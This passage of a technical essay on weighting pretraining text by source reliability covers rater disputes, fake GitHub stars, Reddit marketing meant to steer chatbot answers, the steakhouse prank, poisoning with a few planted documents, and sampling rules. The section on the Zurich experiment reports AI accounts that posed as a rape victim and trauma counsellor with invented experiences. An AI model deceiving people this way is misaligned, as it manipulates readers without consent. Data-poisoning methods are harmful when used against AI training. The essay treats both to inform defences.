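In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, demanded records from NewsGuard. It later approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services. NewsGuard (2026) sued in February 2026, arguing that the regulator was punishing it for its opinions. The FTC denied retaliating but withdrew its demand for records in April, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. A court denied NewsGuard an injunction,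 and in June the company asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC's actions had caused.

None of this shows whether the ratings are accurate. A developer who relies on them also adopts the raters' judgements about what makes an outlet reliable, so it would be sensible to check how much the training data changes when one rater's scores are left out. The ratings are also too coarse for most of the web, since a news outlet's score can't be used to judge a stranger's advice on boilers.

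A model could in principle learn to predict ratings for pages that have none. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model to give any text a reliability score from 0.1 to 1. They calculated starting scores from Media Bias/Fact Check (40 percent), the media-rating company Ad Fontes (35 percent) and NewsGuard (25 percent). Most of the texts scored above 0.8, so the researchers made less reliable examples by damaging texts and lowering their scores.

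A text from an outlet rated 0.9 gets a score of 0.36 if a program has swapped words for their opposites, such as "good" for "bad". It gets 0.56 if the program has cut words down to their stems, which makes the text ugly but mostly leaves its claims intact. The model's predictions explained 78 percent of the variation in these scores ($R^2 = 0.78$). The researchers tested the model on outlets that were not in the training data, so it could not rely on memorising each outlet's rating.

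But the test measured how well the model predicted the outlet ratings and the penalties for damage, and neither depends on whether a particular claim is true. If a well-rated outlet printed the story about flowing glass in clean prose, the training data would label it reliable. The model may be useful for finding garbled text, but the published test gives little reason to think it can detect well-written mistakes.

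### Checking the training text itself

Some recent projects check the documents themselves for errors. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 documents from each of several sources into three groups: no factual error, a factual error, or nothing whose factuality could be judged. Synthetic documents written by a model contained more errors than real ones, but the gap narrowed as the synthetic documents were produced from more real text.

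The same approach could supply accuracy estimates for websites or forums. If a source is right about 80 percent of the time, around 250 randomly chosen claims are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 5 percentage points. This margin covers only sampling error. If a judge marks claims as correct because it shares the source's misconception, checking more documents won't remove that error.

People can check claims more carefully than an automatic judge can. For *SMOL* (2025), a collection of translations, three people rated the factual accuracy of each of 584 documents and explained their ratings with sources. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.87 for each pair of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That took 1,752 ratings for a collection that is tiny compared with pretraining data, so careful human checks are more useful for testing an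 automatic judge than for replacing it.

Another option is to correct documents instead of weighting them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removed incorrect claims from documents and merged the remaining claims into a new training set, to measure the effect on a model's tendency to make things up. It did this for finetuning, a later and much smaller stage of training than pretraining. In pretraining, the same approach could keep a good repair guide and remove its one incorrect sentence, but checking every claim would take far more work than checking a sample from each source.

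*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the closest example from actual pretraining. The model's developers used a series of filters to find factual web documents. They also trained on rewritten versions of factual pages, at first mostly from Russian-language encyclopedias and a knowledge base built for search. They had tested the rewriting in short runs of continual pretraining, which is further next-token training of an already trained model. In longer runs with much more data, the expected gains on factual questions did not appear, and some scores were lower than in the short runs.

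The developers then rewrote pages from the wider collection of factual documents. They credit most of the final model's gains on factual questions to this rewriting and to collection and filtering that missed fewer useful documents. These results support finding more factual text and presenting it in several ways. They don't show that removing false text helps, since a page can contain many factual claims and some of them can be false.

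### Where the estimates fail

Most forum accounts make too few checkable claims for a reliable estimate of their accuracy. If an author is right on 8 of 10 claims, a standard 95 percent interval for their accuracy runs from 49 to 94 percent, so their log-odds weight could be anywhere from about zero to 2.8. An author who is right on three of three would get an infinite weight and outvote everybody else. Mixing the author's record with the forum's average accuracy, as with the joke rates earlier, prevents this. If the average is 70 percent and counts as 20 claims, the estimate for the author with three correct claims is 74 percent. But most accounts then end up with nearly the same weight.

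Many claims can't be checked against a known answer. Dong and colleagues at Google could label only 26 percent of their extracted facts using Freebase, a large public database of facts, even though those facts were already in the simplest possible form. Advice such as "Bleed the radiator with the heating off" doesn't fit that form, and whether a repair is worth the money has no single answer because it depends on the owner.

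Even a numerical question can have more than one right answer. In a small sample of the stock data, 46 percent of the disagreements came from differences in meaning, such as whether a dividend covered a quarter or a year. Bloomberg's measured accuracy was only 83 percent, possibly because it defined some statistics differently. Another site scored 6 percent because it had stopped updating its data more than a month earlier. Its figures may have been right when it published them, like many of the obsolete answers on Stack Overflow.

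Accuracy also varies by subject. A physicist who is right about glass may be no better than anyone else on vaccines, so a single score could overrate the physicist's claims about vaccines. Scoring each subject separately avoids this but leaves less evidence for each score. An author with 40 checkable claims spread evenly over eight subjects has five per subject. In the tests on stock data, estimating accuracy separately for each type of figure raised the share of correct values from 91.3 to 92.9 percent, but on the flight data it made the results slightly worse.

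Errors that most sources share are the hardest to catch, because the loop treats them as true and lowers the estimated accuracy of sources that disagree. The researchers examined 20 mistakes that the best method made on the flight data. In seven of them, more than half of the sites gave the wrong value, and better estimates of accuracy or copying would not have helped. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, face the same difficulty with documents that a model retrieves to answer a question. They score each document by how closely its meaning matches the others, and acknowledge that unreliable documents can get high scores when they are in the majority. They expect this to be rare in search results, but it is what happens with a popular misconception.

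When most sources share an error, only answers from outside the collection can correct it. If seven of ten authors say that old windows are thicker at the bottom because glass flows, a developer who adds a reliable reference on glass will trust those seven less and the other three more on related questions. Someone still has to suspect the claim, or include it in a random check, before looking it up.

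## Guarding votes and account records against manipulation

The methods described so far assume that nobody is manipulating the metadata. That assumption is weaker once a score helps decide what a language model learns or recommends, because people who would gain from a higher score have a reason to fake one. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) opens with the social scientist Donald Campbell's idea that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

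If $k$ fake votes cost $c$ each and raise the chance of a gain $G$ by $p$, buying them pays whenever

$$pG > kc$$

For a cut-off of 3 on Reddit, $k$ is only 2, so manipulation takes very little effort, though for a long time there was also very little to gain from it.

AI search has increased the reward for manipulating Reddit. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) cites an analysis from late 2024 in which Reddit appeared in 97.5 percent of product review searches on Google. Marketing firms now sell placement in chatbots' answers, and one of them, Profound, reached a valuation of over $1 billion in 2026, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM does this work, said ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day of their creation.

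Most of this effort probably targets search, because influencing a model through training takes longer and a marketer can't easily tell whether a post changed the model. But a post written to mislead a search assistant stays on the forum until somebody removes it, and the next crawl may collect it as training text.

### Six million suspected fake stars

Some developers use GitHub stars to select code for training, but stars are for sale, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Hao He and colleagues searched the records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 and flagged 6.0 million, just under 2 percent, as suspected fakes.

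Their program looks for two patterns. The simpler one is an account that stars a single project, does at most one other thing there on the same day and never acts again. This pattern accounted for 1.06 million stars. The other 4.93 million came from accounts acting in lockstep, in groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects where each project got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. A seller who controls a pool of accounts and promises quick delivery tends to produce this second pattern, while strangers rarely pick the same ten projects at the same times.

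Fake accounts also star popular projects as cover, so a project with some fake stars hasn't necessarily bought any. The researchers therefore kept only projects where suspected fakes made up more than 10 percent of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. That left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

Nobody has a complete list of fakes to test the program against, but it did find 81 percent of the projects in a malware campaign that others had already documented. GitHub had also deleted 90 percent of the flagged projects, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57 and 4 percent, so the evidence against individual accounts is weaker.

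Most of the deleted projects had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that they were probably disguised malware. They also read a random sample of 299 surviving projects that had neither trended on GitHub nor had links to published software packages. About 31 percent were spam or phishing, 20 percent were tutorials or demonstrations, and 15 percent concerned AI.

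Fake stars became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, fake-star campaigns had promoted 16.7 percent of the projects that gained at least 50 stars. So although fakes are a small share of all stars, they can lift many low-quality projects above a modest cut-off. Whether selecting code by stars improves a model at all is a separate question.

Account age wouldn't have helped much, because accounts in the lockstep groups stayed active about as long as ordinary users who give stars. Project age is more useful, because 84 percent of the projects with campaigns were active for less than ten days. A developer could require a few months of activity, including bug reports and comments from outsiders, which the researchers found the lockstep accounts rarely produced.

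Subtracting fake stars doesn't fully correct a count, because they lead some real users to add stars too. In the researchers' statistical model, 1 percent more fake stars was associated with 0.07 percent more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months, the effect of fake stars turned negative.

### Marketing on Reddit

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 that the site was blocking up to 23 million views of spam and revoking nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day (PPC Land, *Reddit at 21*, 2026). In July the company said its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter. Reddit checks accounts at sign-up and uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour. It also asks suspected bots to verify themselves, according to Social Media Today.

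Reddit also said that users saw 20 percent less spam. The Star and Social Media Today describe this as a fall from a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* describes it as a fall from the previous three months. Reddit says it is catching more spam mainly because its tools have improved. None of these figures measures how many fake votes remain in the scores. Still, given these figures, it seems better to collect scores weeks after a post appears, when Reddit has had time to revoke some of the fake votes.

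The moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, described a subtler method in 2026. Someone posts a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype, and regular members answer and vote sincerely. Accounts working for a brand then mention its products in the busy thread. Because the thread's score is genuine, a developer who weights comments by the popularity of their thread would give the advertising extra weight too. The moderators found these campaigns largely by learning to spot the patterns by eye. They responded by confining posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads.

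Operators often give these accounts ordinary histories on unrelated subjects before using them to advertise. Marketers can also buy accounts with such histories. One marketer quoted in 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* recommends "an aged Reddit account with a lot of trust". Karma is also easy to earn. For *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers created five openly labelled bot accounts and earned about 100 karma for each within a few weeks, partly by commenting in communities about games.

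An account's age and total karma are weak evidence of a particular post's quality. A separate record for each subject is harder to exploit, because a year of sensible comments about houseplants would not add weight to an account's posts about peptides. Reddit now lets users hide their posting history, and moderators have seen bot farms use this feature. A developer with a full archive can probably rebuild the history from the threads.

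### The Zurich bots

Automated accounts can also earn real votes. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, another model chose one in a knock-out tournament, and a researcher checked it for harm before an account posted it. In some cases the models also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender and politics, based on that person's past posts. Depending on the version, 9 to 18 percent of the replies earned a delta, compared with 3 percent of human comments.

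The accounts collected over 10,000 comment karma. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments, so they averaged more than five points each, above the Dolma collection's cut-off of 3. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The comments were persuasive, popular and apparently sincere, but some contained invented personal experience. A check for fake votes would have found nothing, because the votes came from real readers.

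The team says no user of the subreddit raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers disclosed it. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's top lawyer said the company hadn't known about it either. But he also said Reddit had detected many of the accounts, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit has since banned all the accounts.

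*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a released set of 1,532 of the comments, so a developer can find and delete those comments in an archive. A company running a similar campaign would have no reason to publish its list.

### London's favourite steakhouse

In October 2024, users of r/London began praising Angus Steakhouse, a restaurant chain, in the hope that Google's AI would send tourists there instead of to better places, according to Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google's AI to Keep Tourists Out*. InsideHook's *Reddit Users Figured Out How to Trick Google’s Algorithm* reports that the chain soon topped a search for London's best steak sandwich, though it apparently hadn't reached Google's AI Overviews yet. Reddit users had already discussed feeding fake posts to AI in February 2024, after the Google licence became public, according to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search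 pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*.

Checks on accounts are nearly useless here because the people involved could have ten years of honest posts, and their upvotes would be real votes for the joke. The best evidence is in the surrounding discussion, where they explained what they were doing. A developer who separates the reviews from that discussion loses the explanation and keeps only enthusiastic, well-rated recommendations for a steakhouse.

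### Whether older data is safer

One precaution is to use only text from before 2023. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and before then few people had any reason to plant posts to influence a language model. But older votes aren't free of manipulation. Earlier work cited by He et al. identified more than 63,000 suspected fake accounts on GitHub between 2015 and 2019. Old text also contains plenty of jokes, including the glue comment.

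The date a thread was copied matters as much as the date it was posted. The marketer who recommended aged accounts also described adding comments to pages that already rank well in search, so an old thread can contain new advertising. Users can also edit their old comments. An archive copied before 2023 avoids both problems, but a 2019 thread downloaded today may have either one.

Discarding everything newer would lose years of useful text, and the evidence that recent Reddit answers are much worse is mixed. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran detectors of machine-written text on 223,775 comments from 149 communities. By one detector, machine-written comments in communities where people seek information fell by 5.7 percent relative to the other communities after ChatGPT's release. This comparison would miss a rise that affected all communities equally.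 Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts the AI-generated share of Reddit at around 5 percent. Neither figure measures planted text, since companies also pay people to write it. It seems reasonable to trust older votes more and to use recent text mainly from forums with active moderators.

### Defences

Ignoring late or clustered votes requires knowing when each vote was cast and by which account. GitHub publishes this for stars, but Reddit archives contain only totals. Comparing two copies of an archive from different dates is a rough substitute. If a comment had 4 points for a year and then gained 60 in a week, the new votes are suspicious, although a link from a popular page could have the same effect. Ignoring late votes also gives more weight to early votes, which already influence later voters.

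Moderators' removals are harder to buy in an established forum. Moderators made more than 52 percent of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025. Gilbert, who moderates r/AskHistorians, writes that her team removes everything except in-depth answers, including jokes and bare links. An answer that has survived there for a month has passed a much stricter test than a score of 3, and a developer collecting training data can wait a month. However, Gilbert says her team has sometimes banned real people by mistake. Forums with no independent moderators are a bigger problem, since some of Ahmed's customers created their own subreddits and moderated them.

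He and colleagues suggest that GitHub could give more weight to stars from active users and from developers who actually use the project. A developer who can't identify voters can still cap each author's influence. If account $a$ wrote $n_a$ documents and the cap is $C$, each document gets the weight

$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{n_a}\right)$$

If each account is capped at 50 comments, an account with 2,000 comments counts as much as one with 50. Spreading those 2,000 comments evenly across ten accounts would still get 500 counted, so the cap only forces a manipulator to maintain more accounts. The cap also reduces the contribution of prolific experts, which is a good reason to exempt authors whose claims have held up when checked.

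Another defence is to require agreement among people who usually disagree. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write notes that add context to posts and lets others rate them. Its basic model predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. The program infers $f_u$, the user's side in the main disagreement, from past ratings, and $f_n$ is the note's appeal to that side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the support for the note that taking sides doesn't explain, and a note needs a high $i_n$ to appear publicly.

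Suppose a helpful rating is 1, an unhelpful one is 0, $\mu$ is 0.5, every $i_u$ is 0, and the two camps have $f_u$ of 1 and −1. If everyone in both camps rates a note helpful, its $i_n$ is about 0.5. If only the first camp votes, and everyone in it rates the note helpful, $i_n$ and $f_n$ need to add up to about 0.5. The model penalises $i_n^2$ more heavily than $f_n^2$. If the penalty is five times as heavy, $i_n$ is about 0.08, and another thousand votes from the same camp would barely change it.

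Only Reddit's owner could apply this method to the site, because it requires knowing how each user voted. It would help most with political claims. It would help less with claims about steakhouses, where there are no obvious camps, or with jokes and false beliefs that people of all political views share, such as the belief that glass flows.

### Planted documents and low weights

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about the same small number of planted documents can affect models of very different sizes. A developer therefore can't count on a larger training set to dilute planted documents.

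Down-weighting planted documents offers only limited protection. If an effect requires $k$ appearances in training, giving the documents a weight of $w$ raises the number needed to $k/w$. At a weight of 0.2, an attacker needs five times as many documents, which is a small obstacle when a program writes them. Removing the documents that the developer catches prevents them from having any effect on training.

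A low weight can be enough for jokes and honest mistakes, because a filter doesn't prompt people to write more of them. When there is strong evidence that someone planted a text, such as accounts repeatedly voting in lockstep or a match with a known campaign, removing it is worth the loss of a few innocent posts. An account's age alone isn't strong evidence. Removing everything from new accounts would exclude genuine newcomers and still keep posts from older accounts that manipulators had bought.

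## Removing text or sampling it less often

Most posts are neither clearly planted nor clearly good. A developer has a score for each post, from votes, a quality classifier or the source's record, and must use it to decide how many times the post appears in training. For example, a half-serious comment about bleeding radiators that a classifier rates at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 may appear never, once or several times, depending on the rule the developer picks.

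### Cut-offs and random keeping

A hard cut-off at 0.5 removes the radiator comment but keeps a nearly identical one rated 0.51. The cut-off takes little compute and does little damage if most scores are close to 0 or 1. If many posts score around 0.5, small scoring errors determine which of them are used in training.

Random keeping gives each text a chance of surviving that rises with its score. OpenAI used it on the web crawl for GPT-3 in 2020. For each document, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 minus its score. OpenAI set the distribution's parameter to 9. A draw then exceeds $x$ with probability $(1+x)^{-9}$, so a document with score $s$ survives with probability

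$$(1 + (1 - s))^{-9} = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

(A textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1, and with that version the rule would keep everything. OpenAI's software used a version that starts at 0.)

The rule always keeps a document with a score of 1. The chance of being kept falls to about 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5 and 0.2 percent at 0, so the rule is strict even with highly rated documents. The two radiator comments, with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, have chances of 2.5 and 2.8 percent, so the rule treats them almost alike and will probably drop both.

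In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI says it wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike its examples of good text. A good recipe or a transcript of a village meeting could score close to 0 because it resembles none of those examples, and a hard cut-off would remove every such page. The random rule keeps one in 512 of the pages that score 0.

This gives any single low-scoring page little chance of being kept, but such pages are so common that they can still make up a noticeable part of the result. If 950 of 1,000 documents score 0 and 50 score 0.9, the rule keeps about 2 of the first group and 21 of the second on average, so 8 percent of the surviving documents have a score of 0. Some spam also gets in this way, because the rule doesn't distinguish it from the village meeting page.

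### Repeating the best text

Both of these rules use a text at most once. A developer can also raise a text's weight above 1 by repeating it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which produced the Dolma collection, did this for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains the method in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

After applying rules about form and removing duplicates, Ai2 had 9.7 billion web documents. A program sorted them into 24 topics. A quality classifier then ranked the documents within each topic, and Ai2 divided each ranking into 20 tiers. The classifier's examples of good text again included answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive. Because a recipe is ranked only against other pages about food, the classifier's tendency to score some subjects higher doesn't change how much of each subject goes into the training data.

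For each topic, a curve gives the number of times a text appears, depending on its position $x$ in the ranking, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < a \\ C\,(x-a)^p\, e^{\lambda (x-a)} & \text{if } x \ge a \end{cases}$$

Ai2 set $a$ to 0.4, which discards the bottom 40 percent. A program then searches for values of $C$, $p$ and $\lambda$ that meet three conditions. The area under the curve must equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available. The top tier may appear at most 7 times on average, a limit that Ai2 found by experiment. The curve must never fall as quality rises.

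Suppose a topic has to supply exactly as many tokens as it holds. A curve with $p = 3$, $\lambda = 0$ and $C = 30.9$ meets this requirement. The table compares this curve with a cut-off that keeps the top half and uses it twice.

| Position within the topic | Copies with a cut-off | Copies with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 45 percent | 0 | 0.001 |
| 50 to 55 percent | 2 | 0.06 |
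| 65 to 70 percent | 2 | 0.65 |
| 70 to 75 percent | 2 | 1.1 |
| 90 to 95 percent | 2 | 4.5 |
| Top 5 percent | 2 | 5.9 |

An average of 0.65 copies means the program keeps about 65 of every 100 texts in that tier. A text just above the 40 percent line gains almost nothing over one just below it, because this curve starts at zero. A text that moves up one tier in the middle of the ranking gains a fraction of a copy.

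The curve makes the classifier's mistakes at the top of the ranking more harmful. In this example, the top-ranked tenth of the texts supplies about half of the training tokens, so any text wrongly placed there is repeated. The gibberish that Seo and colleagues found at the top of a similar classifier's ranking would appear about six times, and so would a clear, friendly, but false explanation of how glass flows.

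Ai2 compared its upsampling method with four cut-offs, which kept between the top 5 and the top 50 percent of the text, by training billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. It measured how many bits per byte each model used to encode the correct answers to test questions, where fewer is better. Compared with the best cut-off for each kind of test, upsampling reduced the figure from 1.031 to 1.000 for general questions (3 percent), from 0.843 to 0.740 for mathematics (12 percent) and from 0.880 to 0.719 for code (18 percent).

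The gain may be smaller than that. In a second experiment in the same report, a model trained with quality upsampling and no adjustment of topics scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809. These scores still beat every cut-off, but by about 1, 3 and 8 percent. Until someone explains the difference between the two experiments, the smaller gains are the safer estimate.

A year later Reflection AI adopted the method for its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company kept the top nine tiers, or 45 percent of its English web tokens, and repeated the best of them only about twice. Sampling those nine tiers evenly would have needed roughly 10 percent more computation to reach the same result, and Reflection treats differences under 5 percent as noise. Replacing the DCLM classifier with Reflection's own saved about 35 percent by the same measure. A developer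 with limited time would therefore probably gain more by improving the score than by refining the curve.

How often a text is repeated in training can also depend on metadata alone. *K2-V2* (2025) removed duplicates from its crawl but recorded how many copies each text had. A text with 2 to 5 copies got a weight of 3, one with up to 100 a weight of 5, one with up to 1,000 a weight of 8, and one with more than that a weight of 10. The paper calls duplication only an indirect sign of quality. Under this rule, a copypasta joke posted in 2,000 Reddit threads would get the highest weight if each comment were treated as a separate text. *FineWeb2* (2025) adds that such hand-picked levels don't transfer well between languages, because a smaller collection contains fewer copies of everything.

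### Scaling the loss

A developer can multiply each text's training loss by its weight $w_d$ instead of sampling some texts less often. On average, the gradient points in the same direction as it does with sampling. For example, a text contributes $0.2\,L_d$ to the expected total loss whether it appears with probability 0.2 or always appears with its loss multiplied by 0.2.

The radiator comment is then certain to have a small influence, whereas sampling it less often gives it a small chance of having its full influence. The difference hardly matters for common kinds of text, because the chances even out over thousands of similar posts. It could matter a lot for the only page about a rare subject.

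Scaling a text's loss doesn't save computation, because the model has to process the whole text first. Training on a trillion tokens at a weight of 0.2 takes as much computation as training on them at full weight, while sampling a fifth of them takes a fifth as much. This makes scaling hard to justify for large amounts of mediocre text.

The main advantage of loss weighting is that the weight can change within a document. In a Reddit thread, a developer could set the loss to zero for a joke and keep the full loss for the serious reply underneath. The joke would still serve as context for the reply, but training would not make the model more likely to write the joke.

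### Shares for whole sources

Developers often set weights for whole sources instead of single texts. If a source holds $N$ tokens and gets a share $p$ of a training run of $R$ tokens, each of its texts appears on average

$$\frac{pR}{N}$$

times. A forum with 100 billion tokens and a 1 percent share of a 6-trillion-token run supplies 60 billion tokens, so each post appears 0.6 times. Without a further score, the radiator comment gets exactly the same weight as the best answer on the forum.

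If a forum's share of the training data stays fixed, filtering out its jokes gives the remaining posts more weight. For example, if the developer removes half of the forum's text as jokes and leaves its share at 1 percent, each remaining post appears 1.2 times on average instead of 0.6. This doubles the weight of sincere errors as well as true posts. To avoid this, the developer has to cut the forum's share in proportion to the text removed, in this case to 0.5 percent.

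Ai2 sampled some sources more heavily than others for Olmo 3's pretraining data. *Dolma 3 Pool*, the collection before sampling, held 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages, and the equivalent of 4.51 trillion went into training. Program code grew from 137 to 409 billion tokens, so each file appeared about three times. Web pages about mathematics appeared about four and a half times. Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank from 3.69 to 2.51 billion tokens.

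Ai2 didn't choose all of these numbers by judgement. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how to learn shares by experiment:

1. Train many small models, each on a different random mixture of the sources.
2. Test every model, and for each test fit a formula that predicts the result from the shares.
3. Search for the shares with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on how often any source repeats.

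The researchers compared how small models of different sizes ranked the same mixtures. Rankings from models with 15 million parameters or more had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters. The researchers recommend about $3(m+1)$ small models for $m$ sources, which is 15 models for 4 sources and 195 for 64. Giving each of 10,000 subreddits its own share would take about 30,000 models, so a developer would have to group the subreddits first, perhaps into jokes, advice and news.

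Sources also change during a project. Chen and colleagues simulated five rounds of changes, ending with 64 sources, and recalculated only the affected shares each time. This required 74 percent fewer small models than recalculating every share. The resulting mixture beat one with shares proportional to source size by 11.6 percent, which was 95 percent of the gain from recalculating everything.

The quality of shares learned this way depends on what the tests cover. When Ai2 searched for the best mixture for general questions, the resulting model scored 0.643 bits per byte on mathematics, compared with 0.586 for a mixture chosen for mathematics (lower is better). If no test involves satire, the search may remove it all, even if users later expect the model to recognise it. Nor will the search reduce a forum's share for spreading a popular misconception that no test covers.

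### Turning threads into questions

Ai2's earlier Dolma collection included Reddit posts, but the list of pretraining sources for Olmo 3 has no separate entry for Reddit. For a later, shorter training stage of 100 billion tokens, Ai2 selected subreddits on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite each pair of post and comment as multiple-choice questions in seven formats.

This produced 21.6 billion tokens, of which Ai2 used 5.9 billion. To test the material, it continued training one model on 5 billion tokens of the questions and 5 billion of web text, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The model trained with the questions scored 3 points higher on MMLU and over 2 points higher on a group of tests outside science and technology. These tests are also multiple-choice, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

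Instead of adjusting how much a comment counts, rewriting keeps only what is useful in it. It removes bad spelling, insults and the dependence on the rest of the thread. It may also remove jokes, since they are hard to turn into sensible exam questions. But it could make a sincere mistake worse. If a comment repeats the story about flowing glass and the rewriting model doesn't detect the error, the story becomes the correct answer to a question, and any correction that followed in the thread is lost.

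### What selection loses

All of these methods make the training data less varied, because a score also reflects subject and style. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) applied GPT-3's Pareto rule with parameters from 1 to 8, which discarded between 41 and 93 percent of a crawl. The share of text resembling books held steady until the filter discarded around 60 percent, then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall earlier. Models trained on the most heavily filtered data did worse on average than those trained on more mildly filtered data. Gao suggests that a strict filter mostly selects text with superficial features that the classifier scores highly.

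Filters can easily remove technical writing that is worth keeping. Reflection found that a widely used set of rules for filtering pages by their form would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the mathematics, code and science pages it eventually chose for Beam, about 1.8 trillion tokens. Reflection avoided this by first sorting pages by subject, then giving each subject its own rules.

Weighting by value can also change a collection's mix of subjects. In *CuraWeb* (2026), arts and entertainment was the largest subject before sampling, at 9.3 percent, and health was the largest afterwards, at 9.1 percent. The developers wanted this shift towards information-rich subjects, but it is a drawback for anyone worried about earnest errors, because ordinary readers struggle to tell good health advice from bad.

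Language filters can remove dialect text before any quality score is applied. The Decoder reports that for the first version of Dolma, Ai2 kept every text that its language detector classified as English with at least 50 percent confidence, to avoid excluding minority dialects. For Olmo 3, it required 65 percent. A comment that switches between standard English and Nigerian Pidgin could meet the 50 percent threshold but not the 65 percent one, and once it is removed, a higher weight later can't restore it.

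A model learns less each time it rereads the same text, but Chen and colleagues cite work that found almost no harm from up to four passes. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes training for four passes over 570 billion high-quality tokens.

### When a low weight is better

The limit on useful repetition gives developers a rough way to choose between removing text and sampling it less often. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of clearly good text. For a run of 3 trillion tokens, removing everything else is reasonable, because training on the good text three times does little harm. For a run of 10 trillion, the developer must either repeat the good text ten times or add some mediocre text, and adding mediocre text at a low weight looks better. Reflection's experiments fit this pattern. Keeping only the top three tiers worked best in its smallest runs, and keeping the top six worked best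 in its largest. Reflection kept the top nine for Beam because the final run was much larger still.

Rarity matters as well. If 20 borderline posts are the only ones that explain how to repair a discontinued boiler, a cut-off just above their score removes all of them. If each post survives with probability $q$, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^{20}$$

This is 99 percent with $q$ at 0.2 and 41 percent under GPT-3's rule at a score of 0.5. For a subject with 20,000 good pages, the same borderline posts add almost nothing, and the developer can drop them. It therefore makes sense to be strict with common subjects and lenient with rare ones, which isn't possible with a single cut-off for the whole collection.

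Removing text is better than sampling it less often when even one appearance does damage, as with private addresses and phone numbers, or when the text has no value, as with gibberish. A developer can also keep a useful but unreliable post at full weight and label it with its source.

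## Labelling text with its source during training

When a developer puts a source label before each text, the model learns to predict the text given that label. For a document with label $c$, the loss becomes

$$L_d = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Source labels are meant to help the model learn different patterns for different sources, so that it can write a joke under a joke forum's label without making the same joke elsewhere.

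Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect with a model that has read only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model's prediction is an average over the possible sources $f$:

$$p(x_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid \text{context}, f)\, p(f \mid \text{context})$$

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, which depends entirely on the text so far. Suppose the text is "To keep the cheese on a pizza, add some", and the next word is "glue" 30 percent of the time in a joke forum but 0.1 percent of the time on a cookery site. If the model assigns a 10 percent probability to the source being the joke forum, it gives "glue" a probability of 3.1 percent. If a few flippant words earlier raise the joke forum's probability to 50 percent, the probability of "glue" rises to 15 percent. A label that names the cookery site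 makes the estimate unnecessary, and the probability of "glue" falls to 0.1 percent.

### From control codes to web addresses

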